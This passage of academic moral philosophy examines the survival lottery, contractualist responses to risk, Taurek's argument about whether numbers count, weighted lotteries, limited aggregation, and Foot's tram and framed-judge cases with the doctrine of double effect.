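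Singer knows that insurers face the same problem and reduce it by charging higher premiums to drivers who have accidents, but he sees no similar solution for the lottery. People put up with some waste of tax revenue, he says, but would not accept waste that makes them more likely to be called on to die. This prediction is reasonable, though members could still be much safer than outsiders despite the waste. The society could also charge smokers a higher subscription. Insurers do this without deciding who is to blame for a particular illness, because they only need to know which groups fall ill more often.

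### Who has reason to join

People's risks also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with prudence. Let r be one person's yearly risk of fatal organ failure and R the average risk among members. If the society has N members, NR of them fall ill each year and the computer has to find NR/k donors. Every member therefore has a risk of R/k of dying in the draw. With perfect transplants this replaces the original risk, so a person gains from joining only if

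r > R/k

In the previous section's example, half the population has a yearly risk of 0.5 in 10,000 and the other half 5.5 in 10,000. The average is 3 in 10,000, so if each donor saves four patients, a general lottery gives everyone a risk of 0.75 in 10,000. That is higher than the healthier half's original risk, so they have reason to stay out.

| Arrangement | Risk in the healthier half (per 10,000) | Risk in the other half (per 10,000) | Deaths a year |
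|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 0.5 | 5.5 | 300 |
| Everyone in one pool | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| Only the less healthy half joins | 0.5 | 1.375 | 94 |
| Each half has its own pool | 0.125 | 1.375 | 75 |

The society survives even when the healthier half stays away. An ordinary insurance pool only shares out losses, so everyone with a below-average risk has a reason to leave. In the lottery, each donor saves several people, so the society can keep members whose risk is somewhat below average. It still loses people with the best organs and the young, who could sensibly wait to join until their risk had risen.

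Separate pools solve this problem. Everyone gains by joining, and the number of deaths is as low as in the single pool, if each pool is large enough to match donors with patients. A smokers' pool would also restore part of the incentive not to smoke. If the arrangements can differ only in the number of deaths, aggregative consequentialism gives no reason to prefer two pools to one, because 75 people die either way.

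However, the solution depends on people not knowing who will fall ill. If a test could show this exactly, healthy people would gain nothing from joining any pool, so the sick could hold a lottery only among themselves.

### Justifying the lottery to each person

Suppose that joining improves every member's prospects, either because everyone's risk is the same or because the society keeps separate pools. An official could then defend the lottery to each person separately, arguing that joining is better for them because it reduces their own yearly risk of death from 3 in 10,000 to 0.75 in 10,000. Since each person stands to gain before the draw, the official is not claiming that other people's gains outweigh that person's loss.

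This lottery is awkward for people who reject aggregation. Contractualists let each person object to a moral principle only on the basis of how it affects that person. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) explains that T. M. Scanlon adopted this restriction partly so that morality would protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good. The lottery sacrifices individuals, yet nobody seems to have a reason to object to it beforehand.

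*Ex ante* contractualists, who compare people's complaints about their prospects, accept this style of argument. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the approach with the example of an imaginary virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

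Korbinian Rüger sets out the argument with numbers in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In his example, full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8 and the risky one an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that we should choose it for all of them, although about a thousand will die. He relies on the *ex ante Pareto principle*, according to which we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any alternative does.

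The survival lottery passes the same test. On Ann's scale, reducing a year's risk from 3 in 10,000 to 0.75 in 10,000 raises her expected value from 9.997 to 9.99925. Singer relies on actual consent, but this argument would apply equally to someone the state had enrolled without asking.

If risks differ, *ex ante* contractualism can support a compulsory lottery that makes some people's prospects worse. In the single pool, the healthier half can complain that their risk has risen by 0.25 in 10,000. Without a lottery, the less healthy half can complain that their risk is 4.75 in 10,000 higher than it needs to be. The less healthy half has the stronger individual complaint, so the healthier half has to join.

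These comparisons assume that dying in the draw is no worse than dying of organ failure. Someone who thought it was w times as bad would gain from joining only if r > wR/k. With equal risks and four patients per donor, a person should still join if they think it is three times as bad, but not if they think it is five times as bad.

### The ex post objection

Scanlon originally defended *ex post* contractualism, on which people can object to the harm a principle eventually does to them, and the objection isn't discounted because the harm was unlikely. One of his reasons was that it would be wrong to have a rule that selected a few people at random and forced them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. He thought this even if the research benefited people so much that the rule improved everyone's prospects. The survival lottery closely resembles this rule.

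Other critics object to discounting the harm to a person because we do not know who that person will be. Suikkanen describes a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. Removing the mine would give you pneumonia, but leaving it will certainly injure one labourer, who will suffer ten times as much harm as you would. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of being injured, so *ex ante* contractualism discounts each one's complaint to a tenth of yours and permits you to leave the mine in place. Reibetanz Moreau replies that we know somebody will be hurt, and that not knowing who does not make the injury matter less.

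Rüger makes a similar objection with 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at one weak box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 boxes of heavy glass, disfiguring the people inside and reducing each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, then under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are painted opaque, so that anyone might be in the weak one, shooting at it gives each hostage an expected well-being of 250/26, or about 9.62, while shooting at the others gives each about 9.52. Under *ex ante* contractualism, you should therefore let one person die to spare 25 people a much smaller harm. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make that difference.

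The two figures are the total well-being in each outcome divided by 26. This is no coincidence. If n people are equally likely to end up in any of n positions, worth v(1), v(2), … v(n), then each person's expected well-being is

(v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n))/n

The option with the greatest sum therefore always gives everyone the best prospects. When people's chances are equal, *ex ante* contractualism must give the same answer as aggregative consequentialism, even though it never adds one person's gains to another's.

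James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents a similar worry as half of a dilemma. If contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If they consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. *Ex post* contractualism seems to forbid the risky vaccine, for instance, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Critics raise the same problem about aviation and bridge building. James defends the *ex ante* approach. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if they applied to ordinary conduct that carries some risk to others.

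*Ex post* contractualism does not clearly condemn the survival lottery either. A member who is drawn and killed can complain of losing his life, but without the lottery a patient could make the same complaint. If they are the same age and would have lived equally well, the complaints are equally strong. To reject the lottery, an *ex post* contractualist has to say that it is worse to be killed for one's organs than to die because nobody provided any. That claim relies on the distinction between killing and letting die that Harris was attacking.

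Attempts to improve the *ex post* view do not remove this difficulty. Suikkanen proposes that people should be able to complain about both the harm they suffer and the risk they lived under. If everyone within each society faces the same risk, the donor and the patient suffer the same harm, but the patient in a society without a lottery has lived under four times the risk. If only the size of the burden counts, the proposal seems to favour the lottery.

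Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, asks whether two policies with the same expected number of deaths can still differ morally. In one example, you must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at a person in front of you or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Zameska thinks *ex post* contractualists must destroy the box, because they owe justification to actual people. The box may be empty, in which case nobody's interests could justify endangering the person in front of the gun. One can reply that anybody in the box would be just as real. Even if Zameska is right, the distinction would hardly affect a large survival lottery. In a population of one million, it is practically certain that some people will suffer organ failure and that the computer will select somebody to save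 them.

Bastian Steuwer instead changes the *ex ante* view. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, he discounts a complaint only when the outcome is objectively open, not when we merely lack information about it. In the earlier choice between Florida and California, the Californian who will die has a particular genetic predisposition. That person faces certain death even if nobody knows who it is, so their complaint has full strength. If a giant roulette wheel chose the victim at random, everybody's complaint would be small.

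This view gives strange results for the survival lottery. Some people's genes may already guarantee that their organs will fail, so they have full complaints against a society that refuses to hold the lottery. If the draw is truly random, all complaints against the lottery are tiny. But if the computer has already stored next year's selections in a sealed file, the people on the list have full complaints against it too. The view therefore implies that the killings are easier to justify if officials wait until the last moment to run the program, which is hard to believe.

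*Ex ante* contractualism also has trouble explaining what society owes the losers afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that it cannot show why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. In the survival lottery, for example, the donor's family could hardly accept a reminder that the odds had been good in place of compensation.

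### Knowing whom one will kill

Frick expects decision-makers to gather whatever information they can reasonably afford, so he does not think that good odds at some earlier time justify whatever follows. In a case that Rüger reports, an expensive test could identify the children whom a vaccine will not help. Frick thinks we may give the vaccine without the test, because we can tell each child that it was very likely to help, given the information we could reasonably afford. This defence would fail if the test were cheap. A survival lottery would likewise become harder to defend as doctors got better at predicting organ failure.

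The timing of the decision matters more. According to Zameska, Frick's "decomposition test" counts only the risks people face at the moment of choice, not how those risks were distributed earlier. When officials give a million children a vaccine, nobody later has to choose to kill a particular child. The survival lottery needs a further decision after the draw, when the surgeons know whose heart they are about to remove and that person's risk has risen from 0.75 in 10,000 to near certainty. They cannot truthfully say that the operation is in the donor's interest. At that point, the test rules out killing an unwilling donor, and it gives a reason to treat the lottery and forced experiments differently from vaccination.

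A defender of the lottery may answer that the operation merely carries out a policy that was in everyone's interest, and that nobody could have had the benefits if surgeons refused to carry it out. This is a good reason to want a binding policy, but it does not show that surgeons may act on the policy against someone who would now die as a result.

Suikkanen notes that Frick also thinks contractualism describes only one of the things that make actions right. On that view, someone could accept that the lottery is justifiable to each person in advance and still think it wrong for another reason, such as a constraint against killing.

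### A member who refuses

Unlike Scanlon's experimental subjects, the members of Singer's lottery have agreed to the killing in advance. The hard case is a member who changes his mind after his number is drawn.

The society cannot simply expel him. Expulsion would return him to a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000, which is far better than certain death, so the threat would deter almost nobody. It could let him go and draw again. If a fraction q of members would refuse, the computer has to find all its donors among the rest, and each willing member's risk rises to

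R/(k(1 − q))

If each donor saves four patients and members face equal risks, half the members could refuse to donate and the willing half would still face only half the risk that outsiders do. If three-quarters refused, the willing members would gain nothing. The people who intended to refuse would do best, since they could receive organs without ever giving any. A society that relied on willing donors would therefore need unusually many honest and brave members.

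The other members could justly feel cheated by a man who refuses, because he has enjoyed a lower risk of death while they accepted the risk of being chosen, and he may be alive only because somebody else kept the same promise. Perhaps he ought to go through with it, but that does not mean they may drag him to the operating theatre. Someone who promises a brother a kidney and backs out at the last minute may deserve reproach, but the surgeon must not take the kidney by force.

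Consent to medical treatment is usually a permission that the patient can withdraw before the operation. If consent to the lottery works the same way, a surgeon who kills a protesting member kills him without consent, whatever the member signed years earlier. Singer could reply that membership is more like a contract, but contracts have limits too. Mill, whom Singer cites in defence of people's freedom to ruin their own health, denied in *On Liberty* that anyone could make a binding contract to become a slave.

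The best argument for holding members to their word is that people benefit from being able to bind themselves. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens, and he was better off because they obeyed. But the Sirens' song had impaired his judgement, while a member who refuses to die may be thinking clearly. The member also would not live to benefit from being overruled, as Ulysses did.

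Singer's claim about fairness can still hold. Members who joined freely may have no grounds to call the rules unfair, even if it would be wrong to kill them to enforce those rules. An aggregative consequentialist has to judge enforcement by its effects, and would support it if the lives saved outweighed the fear and distress it caused. The same calculation could justify taking the organs of someone who had never joined.

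## The scarce drug and whether numbers count

A critic of either lottery may object to the killing or to the counting of lives. Philippa Foot's 1967 article describes a case in which only the second objection could apply. A doctor is about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug that the patient needs to survive. Five others then arrive, each of whom would survive on a fifth of that dose. Foot thought we would feel bound to save the five, though with regret. She compared the case to a hospital that could not spare a whole ward for one dangerously ill person while ambulances were bringing in crash victims.

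The patient who goes without dies of his illness. The doctor does not kill him or use his body, and the five would survive just as well if he had never come to the hospital. If the doctor has promised the drug to nobody, anyone who denies that he should save the five must object to counting itself. If he gives the five the drug with probability p, the expected number of survivors is

5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

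This is greatest when p is 1, so aggregative consequentialism tells him to save the five outright.

### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denies that anyone without special obligations has to save the five. He first supposes that I own the drug and that David, the patient who needs the whole dose, is my friend. Many people would allow me to save him. But Taurek argues that if the five deaths were so much worse that I had a duty to prevent them, merely liking David could not release me from that duty. An army doctor with just enough of the drug for five soldiers may not give it to a foreign friend. So either it is wrong for me to save David, or an owner who has no such post never had a duty to save the five.

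To show that saving David instead of the five is not wrong, Taurek supposes that the drug belongs to David, and thinks David may take it himself. If David may put his own survival first, another owner of the drug may put David's survival first too, unless it is wrong to care about David's welfare as much as David does. Taurek concludes that such an owner has no duty to save the five.

Taurek cannot make sense of the claim that five deaths are simply worse than one. If we put that claim to David, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the six people will find the outcome in which they die worse. Taurek would rescue five valuable objects from a fire before a sixth, because together they are worth five times as much to him. With people, he cares about what each of them stands to lose, and nobody suffers the sum of five people's losses, just as many people's minor headaches don't give anyone a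 migraine. He therefore has no reason to favour either side and would toss a coin, even with fifty people on one side.

Taurek does not say that everyone must toss a coin. Lang and Lawlor (2016) argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* that his position is weaker than a duty to give equal chances, and Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads him as also permitting us to save either group outright.

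Taurek's view seems least plausible for public rescuers. A volcano erupts, and a Coast Guard captain has to choose between a crowd at the north end of an island and a handful of people in the south. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to sail north, but he derives it from an agreement the ship's joint owners could have made. Before they knew where they would be, a policy of saving the larger number would have given each of them the best chance of rescue. But if most people live permanently in the north, the southerners have no such reason to agree. Like the healthier half of the population in the previous section, they do better outside a single pool.

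### Parfit's replies

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) thinks Taurek has misunderstood David's permission. David may give priority to *himself*, but it doesn't follow that everyone else may give priority to David. A man may perhaps save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but a passer-by who would lose nothing must not save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts that the passer-by may save the arm. Parfit adds that Taurek's principles would also let us relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony. Few people will find that easier to believe than a duty to save the five. Priority for a friend works like priority for oneself, since losing someone we love is a great loss, and a duty that binds a disinterested owner might not bind us if we would suffer that loss.

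Parfit also defends the idea that suffering can be summed. Someone may decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine because they would involve more suffering, although he would never feel all fifty at once. Parfit argues that if such a sum makes sense within one life, it makes the same sense when fifty people have one headache each. C. S. Lewis had written that two people with toothache do not add up to twice the pain, because nobody feels twice the pain. Parfit asks why Lewis required that one person feel the whole sum, but not that the person feel it all at once.

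This shows that the sum is intelligible, but not that it matters morally. A person has a special reason to care about his own future headaches, and nobody has that reason to care about the headaches of fifty different people. But five deaths are five losses to five people, and we can count them and care about each one without supposing that anyone suffers the total. In *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, Sanders (1988) answers Taurek's contrast between losses *to* people and the loss *of* people, and argues that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

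### Breaking a tie

Taurek and Parfit both appeal to equality. Taurek wants to give each person the same chance, while Parfit ends his article with the words, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to support Parfit's side by starting from a tie. Suppose the doctor can save either of two patients, and it would be fair to toss a coin. A third patient then arrives, whom the doctor can save together with one of them. If he still tosses the coin, he acts as though the newcomer did not exist. The newcomer's life should make a difference, so the doctor should save the pair. By the same reasoning, one of Foot's five patients balances David, and the other four give the doctor reason to save the five.

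This seems to compare people one at a time, without adding up their claims. Michael Otsuka objected that the newcomer's claim is only as strong as that of the patient on the other side, so it outweighs that patient's claim only when combined with a companion's.

Muñoz attacks the appeal to equality by comparing rescue rules with voting rules. A rule is *anonymous* if the result always stays the same when voters swap preferences, and *responsive* if one changed vote is enough to break a tie. Majority rule is both. Unanimity rule, which gives every voter a veto, is anonymous but not responsive, yet it favours no voter over another. Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, because David's interest in living acts as a veto on a duty to save any number of others.

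Muñoz is right that equality alone does not settle the dispute. The Kamm–Scanlon argument also depends on the premise that an additional life at stake should make a difference. That premise is plausible, but it does not imply that the difference is always decisive.

### Weighted lotteries

A weighted lottery gives each group a chance of getting the drug in proportion to its size, so numbers count but the larger group isn't certain to get it. With one patient against five, the one has a one-in-six chance and the five have a five-in-six chance. In Jens Timmermann's version, each person gets one ticket, and the doctor saves the winner and everyone else he can save alongside the winner.

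| Rule | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |

The coin costs two expected lives and the weighted lottery costs two-thirds of a life. With n people against one, the coin costs (n − 1)/2 expected lives, which grows without limit, but the weighted lottery costs

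(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This loss is always less than one life. An aggregative consequentialist will still not accept it unless having a chance makes people's lives better by at least as much. Someone who values fairness for its own sake might think it reasonable.

Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, explains that the compromise is attractive because a weighted lottery adjusts to every newcomer. The rule of saving the greater number does not. If one person is competing with three and another joins the smaller group, the rule still favours the three, so the newcomer makes no difference. Kamm and Scanlon raised the same objection to tossing a coin.

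Adams nevertheless rejects it because of a case in which John, a rescuer, keeps discovering more people. John sees one person on one rock and two on another, holds a weighted lottery, and starts swimming towards the single person, who has won. He then notices a third person on the other rock, so he draws again at odds of one to three, and the larger group wins. Finally, he notices one more person on each rock, making two against four. Those are the proportions of his first lottery, so he has to respect its result and turn back to the first rock, even though each side has gained one person with an equal claim.

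Adams thinks this disrespects their equal importance. But the reversal depends on letting an old draw stand once its proportions turn out to be right. Under Timmermann's version, John has to draw again because the newcomers never had tickets. Adams replies that supporters of weighted lotteries care about proportions and so have no reason to insist on tickets. They could still insist on them without giving up much.

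Parfit's objection applies to all the lotteries. He grants that it is in a way unfair for David to die only because his claim is outweighed, but he thinks a draw merely transfers this bad luck to other people. Fairness may still favour a draw between two people, when nothing is lost by holding one, but the case for a draw is much weaker when it may let five people die instead of one.

### Saving the five without adding

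Barnett's *Save the Five* (2025) starts from the premise that we ought to raise a person's chance of survival whenever doing so makes no difference to other people. Suppose that a die roll yesterday determined which of six strangers went to a small island, while the other five went to a large one. A rescuer who does not know the result can reach only one island. Sailing to the large island gives each stranger a 5/6 chance of survival, compared with 1/6 for the small one.

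Suppose the rescuer could decide separately for each person whether to save him only if his number came up or only if it did not. There are 2⁶, or 64, combinations. In 63 of them, somebody has a 1/6 chance when he could have had 5/6 without reducing anyone else's chance. In the remaining one, each person is saved unless his number comes up, which amounts to sailing to the large island.

A real rescuer has only two of these options, so the argument also assumes that an option required when many are available is still required when only it and one other are available. This assumption is called *contraction consistency*, and Barnett thinks it would be awkward to deny it here.

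Taurek could agree about the island but insist that things change once we know that David is the one who will die. Barnett asks what we would have to learn about the person for this to be so. Learning that the person on the small island comes second in an alphabetical list of surnames can hardly matter, and seeing a photograph does not seem to be enough either. Perhaps detailed knowledge of someone's life would matter, but then Taurek's view would apply only to people we know well and do not especially care about, whereas his original case was about strangers.

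This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts justifications based on people's prospects, but it will not persuade those who think we owe a justification to each person who actually loses. David, lying in the hospital, can say that his own chance is zero, however little the doctor knows about him.

### The separateness of persons

David's complaint resembles a more general objection to aggregation. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarianism applies to a whole society a way of choosing that suits a single person. It makes sense to accept pain at the dentist's today to avoid worse pain next year, because the person who suffers also benefits. When one person suffers and another benefits, the one who suffers is not compensated. Robert Nozick added, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that there are only different people with separate lives, and no larger social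 being whose gain makes up for an individual's sacrifice.

In the drug case, however, this does not favour David, because whether the doctor saves him or the five, the survival of some does not compensate those who die. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) argues that Taurek is insensitive in a way comparable to the classical utilitarian, since additional people's losses should count for something even if they do not make anyone's loss greater. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, goes further, arguing that to fully respect the independent value of separate people, one must think five deaths by torture are five times as bad as one.

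The objection is stronger when the competing losses differ in size. Forty years contain about 21 million minutes, so if every minute of life is worth the same, the formula implies that we should let someone with forty good years ahead die to spare 22 million people the loss of one minute each. A natural reply is that such small losses never add up to anything comparable to a death. Someone can say this without denying that five deaths are worse than one.

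### Limited aggregation

Scanlon gave the best-known example of such a conflict. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, but waiting would leave him in pain until the match ended. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

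Limited aggregation is meant to explain both this and the drug case. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version on which we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. As Tomlin (2017) states the principle in *On Limited Aggregation*, a person's claim to help is stronger the more the help would improve her well-being and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it, and we should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims.

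Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, justifies the cut-off by asking whether we could sympathise with someone who put her own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. We might sympathise with a person who chose to avoid a lifetime in bed rather than save a stranger's life, but not with one who chose to avoid a headache. In the drug case all six claims are equally strong, so all are relevant and the drug should go to the five.

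Parfit had already suggested a different explanation for why we are reluctant to add up small harms. We may want to help Jones because he would be the worst off, rather than because his harm is so much greater than each viewer's. Parfit asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. If we should not, the size of the harm does not fully explain our judgement about Jones.

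### From headaches to lives

Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that people who add up similar harms have to accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He considers a series of harms from death down to a mild headache, with only a small difference between neighbours. One death is less bad than some number of slightly lesser injuries, each of those is less bad than some number of still lesser ones, and so on. If ten lesser harms are worse than one greater harm at each step, and there are ten steps, then 10¹⁰ (ten billion) headaches are worse than one death. The argument depends on "worse than" being *transitive*, meaning that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.

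Limited aggregation accepts each short step but rejects the conclusion. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, illustrates the resulting cycle with three islands and a ship carrying medicine. Without the medicine, one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million on island C will each lose a finger. With suitable assumptions about closeness, limited aggregation favours B over A, C over B, and A over C. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems this cycle creates.

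Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, respond by replacing comparisons between particular claims with a fixed threshold. If arms are above the threshold and fingers below it, the captain should prefer B to both A and C, and the cycle disappears. But then no number of fingers can outweigh an arm. Wherever the threshold lies in Norcross's series, it must separate two harms that hardly differ.

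Risk creates another difficulty. In a case Kowalczyk uses to illustrate older arguments, a million passengers are shipwrecked, one on a desert island and the rest on a milder one, and none of them knows who is on the desert island. If the rescuer sails to the desert island, everyone will have a migraine and nobody will die. If he sails to the milder island, the person on the desert island will die and everyone else will be completely well. A rescuer who refuses to let migraines outweigh a death should sail to the desert island, but each passenger might prefer a one in a million risk of death to a certain migraine. Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) uses risk to argue that no partly aggregative view can be adequate.

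A defender might say that people should never take such risks to avoid a migraine. Kowalczyk's new puzzle rules out this reply. The ship with the medicine is now in fog, and the captain knows only that he can reach a nearer island at once or a further one after a stressful delay. The nearer and further islands are equally likely to be A and B, B and C, or C and A, respectively. Limited aggregation favours the further island in each case. Yet everyone has a one in three chance of rescue whichever way he sails, and would rather avoid the delay. So if the captain follows limited aggregation in every case, he gives every islander worse prospects than if he always sailed to the nearer island.

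### Horton's dilemma

In 2018 Joe Horton argued that limited aggregation also gives inconsistent results when we combine groups. Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, uses hospital wards to restate the problem. Suppose a death counts as 8, paraplegia as 4, a lost limb as 2 and a lost finger as 1, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as its competitor.

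| Ward | Patients | Sum of claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 facing death | 8 |
| B | 5 facing the loss of a limb | 10 |
| C | 100 facing paraplegia | 400 |
| D | 1,000 facing the loss of a finger | 1,000 |

The hospital should treat ward B if it must choose between A and B, and ward D if it must choose between C and D. Now administrators merge A with C and B with D, and the hospital can treat only one merged ward. The fingers are irrelevant beside a death, so under Voorhoeve's principle the hospital compares 408 with 10 and should treat A and C, even though each lost its separate choice.

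One could avoid this by first letting the five limbs outweigh the death, and then letting the fingers outweigh the paraplegia. But suppose the hospital starts with only A and D, and should save the dying patient. A hundred people facing paraplegia then join his ward, and five people facing the loss of a limb join the other. Under this method, the hospital should now abandon the dying patient, even though his ward gained more patients than the other did, and their injuries are worse.

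Hart agrees that this second result would be devastating, but thinks a limited aggregationist can avoid it by matching each claim with the closest relevant one. The lost limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death, so the hundred patients' claims cancel them out and nothing remains to outweigh the death. Hart accepts that merging wards can reverse the verdict, but argues that this is not absurd because claims can interact. Similarly, a football team whose players are better position by position can still lose to one that plays well together.

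Horton imagined a rescuer who should press the buttons for B and D one after the other, but who could press those for A and C if his arms were long enough to reach both pairs at once. Hart answers that it matters whether choosing one group restricts the choice between the others, as it does after a merger, and that the length of the rescuer's arms is irrelevant.

This answers the example about arms, but a problem remains. Before the merger, the hospital could save one of wards A and B and one of wards C and D, and it should save B and D. The merger removes only the pairs A with D and B with C, yet it makes it right to save A and C. Limited aggregation therefore violates contraction consistency, which Barnett's argument against Taurek requires. A limited aggregationist who wants to use that argument has to explain why the principle holds for the six strangers but fails for the wards.

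Despite these problems, Mann (2026) defends the view in a doctoral thesis because it makes sense of common judgements about both kinds of case. The view has a real problem with consistency, but full aggregation implies that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

### Counting lives and killing

The survival lottery, surgeon and trolley cases cannot settle that disagreement, because they compare deaths only with other deaths. An aggregative consequentialist and a limited aggregationist can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still disagree about whether enough headaches could outweigh a death.

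Counting lives also doesn't commit anyone to killing. Foot compares the drug with a serum that doctors could make only by killing someone and using his body. Even if the numbers were the same, Foot thinks the cases would differ, because doctors who withhold the drug are weighing aid to some people against aid to others, whereas making the serum means injuring one person to aid others. Similarly, Taurek says that if the five strangers in his story attacked David and took the drug he owns, they would be murderers. Parfit could agree and still think that a doctor with a drug of his own should give it to the five.

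Someone who refuses to count lives can reject the survival lottery even if letting a patient die is a way of killing him, because the patients' argument also assumes that doctors should kill as few people as possible. But that person cannot say the tram driver should turn simply because one death is better than five.

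## The tram driver and the judge

In the two cases at the centre of Foot's 1967 article, saving five people means killing one, whereas her doctor with a scarce drug to give out kills nobody. The driver of a runaway tram can avoid five men only by steering towards one. In the other case, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge executes somebody for an unsolved crime, and he can save them only by framing an innocent man. Foot thinks we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, although most of us would be appalled at the judge framing an innocent man. She asks why we cannot argue from the driver's case to the judge's.

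One answer is that a judge who frames someone corrupts the legal system. Foot therefore imagines a private individual who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal, and she finds that this still horrifies us.

### The framed innocent before Foot

Critics of utilitarianism had used similar examples for decades. Rosen's *Utilitarianism and the Punishment of the Innocent* (1997) traces the objection to the British Idealists, a school of philosophers influenced by Hegel. In 1876 one of them, F. H. Bradley, told of a sportsman who thrashed his dogs each morning before they had done anything wrong, and called this "good utilitarian punishment". Rosen thinks the objection misrepresents the early utilitarians. William Paley, for example, wanted courts to let fewer guilty people escape, but in 1785 he denied that they should ever knowingly sacrifice an innocent person.

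E. F. Carritt gave the objection its modern form in 1947. If a very cruel crime became common and the police could catch nobody, hanging an innocent man would deter criminals just as well as hanging a guilty one, provided that everyone believed he was guilty. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, replies that Carritt confuses justifying a practice with justifying an act within it. Legislators ask whether a system of punishment will benefit society, while a judge asks what the accused has done. Carritt does not say who would have the authority to hang innocent people, so Rawls imagines an institution, "telishment", that gives senior officials this power during crime waves. Nobody could check how the officials used it, and citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. Rawls concludes that telishment would almost certainly do more harm than good.

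This is a good argument against telishment, but Foot's judge is considering one secret execution, not proposing an institution, and her private individual holds no office. In *Framed*, Binder and Smith (2000) defend Bentham similarly, arguing that he wanted governments to pursue the public good and to be seen doing so, which rules out deceiving the public. They may be right about Bentham, but they are defending a theory of government, and aggregative consequentialism applies to every act.

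Foot's judge derives directly from a sheriff whom H. J. McCloskey described in 1957. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) quotes the passage, in which the sheriff can prevent deadly riots against black people only by framing a black man for rape. Foot left out the racial setting. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, McCloskey (1965) argued that judging rules instead of acts does not help utilitarians, because the most useful system of punishment might also be unjust.

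J. J. C. Smart discusses the sheriff in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with Bernard Williams. In real life, he says, a utilitarian can usually object that the truth might emerge and destroy confidence in the law. The riot is also only probable, while the framed man's death is certain. With five hostages, the execution lowers the expected number of deaths only if the mob would otherwise have more than a one in five chance of killing them. But McCloskey could always strengthen the story until such replies failed, and Smart admits that the utilitarian sheriff must then frame the man. McCloskey had remarked that only Smart was "happy" with this solution, and Smart protests that he is not happy about it at all. He thinks we would rightly fear anyone capable of the act, but he also finds it hard to accept that the sheriff should let hundreds of people die painfully.

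### The doctrine of double effect

Anyone who wants to keep both of the common verdicts needs to find a difference between the driver and the judge. One proposal comes from Catholic moral theology. Thomas Aquinas argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. Later writers developed this into the *doctrine of double effect*, according to which one may sometimes cause as a foreseen side effect a harm that one may not intend as an end or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions:

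1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The driver seems to meet all four conditions. Steering a tram is not wrong in itself, he wants only to avoid the five, and five lives are at stake against one. The five would be just as safe if the other track were empty, so the one man's death is not a means of saving them. The judge fails the second and third conditions, because he uses the execution to satisfy the mob. Foot illustrates the difference by supposing that the victims survive. If the man on the track saves himself by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver does not get off and "brain him with a crowbar", whereas the judge has to have the framed man killed some other way if the hanging fails.

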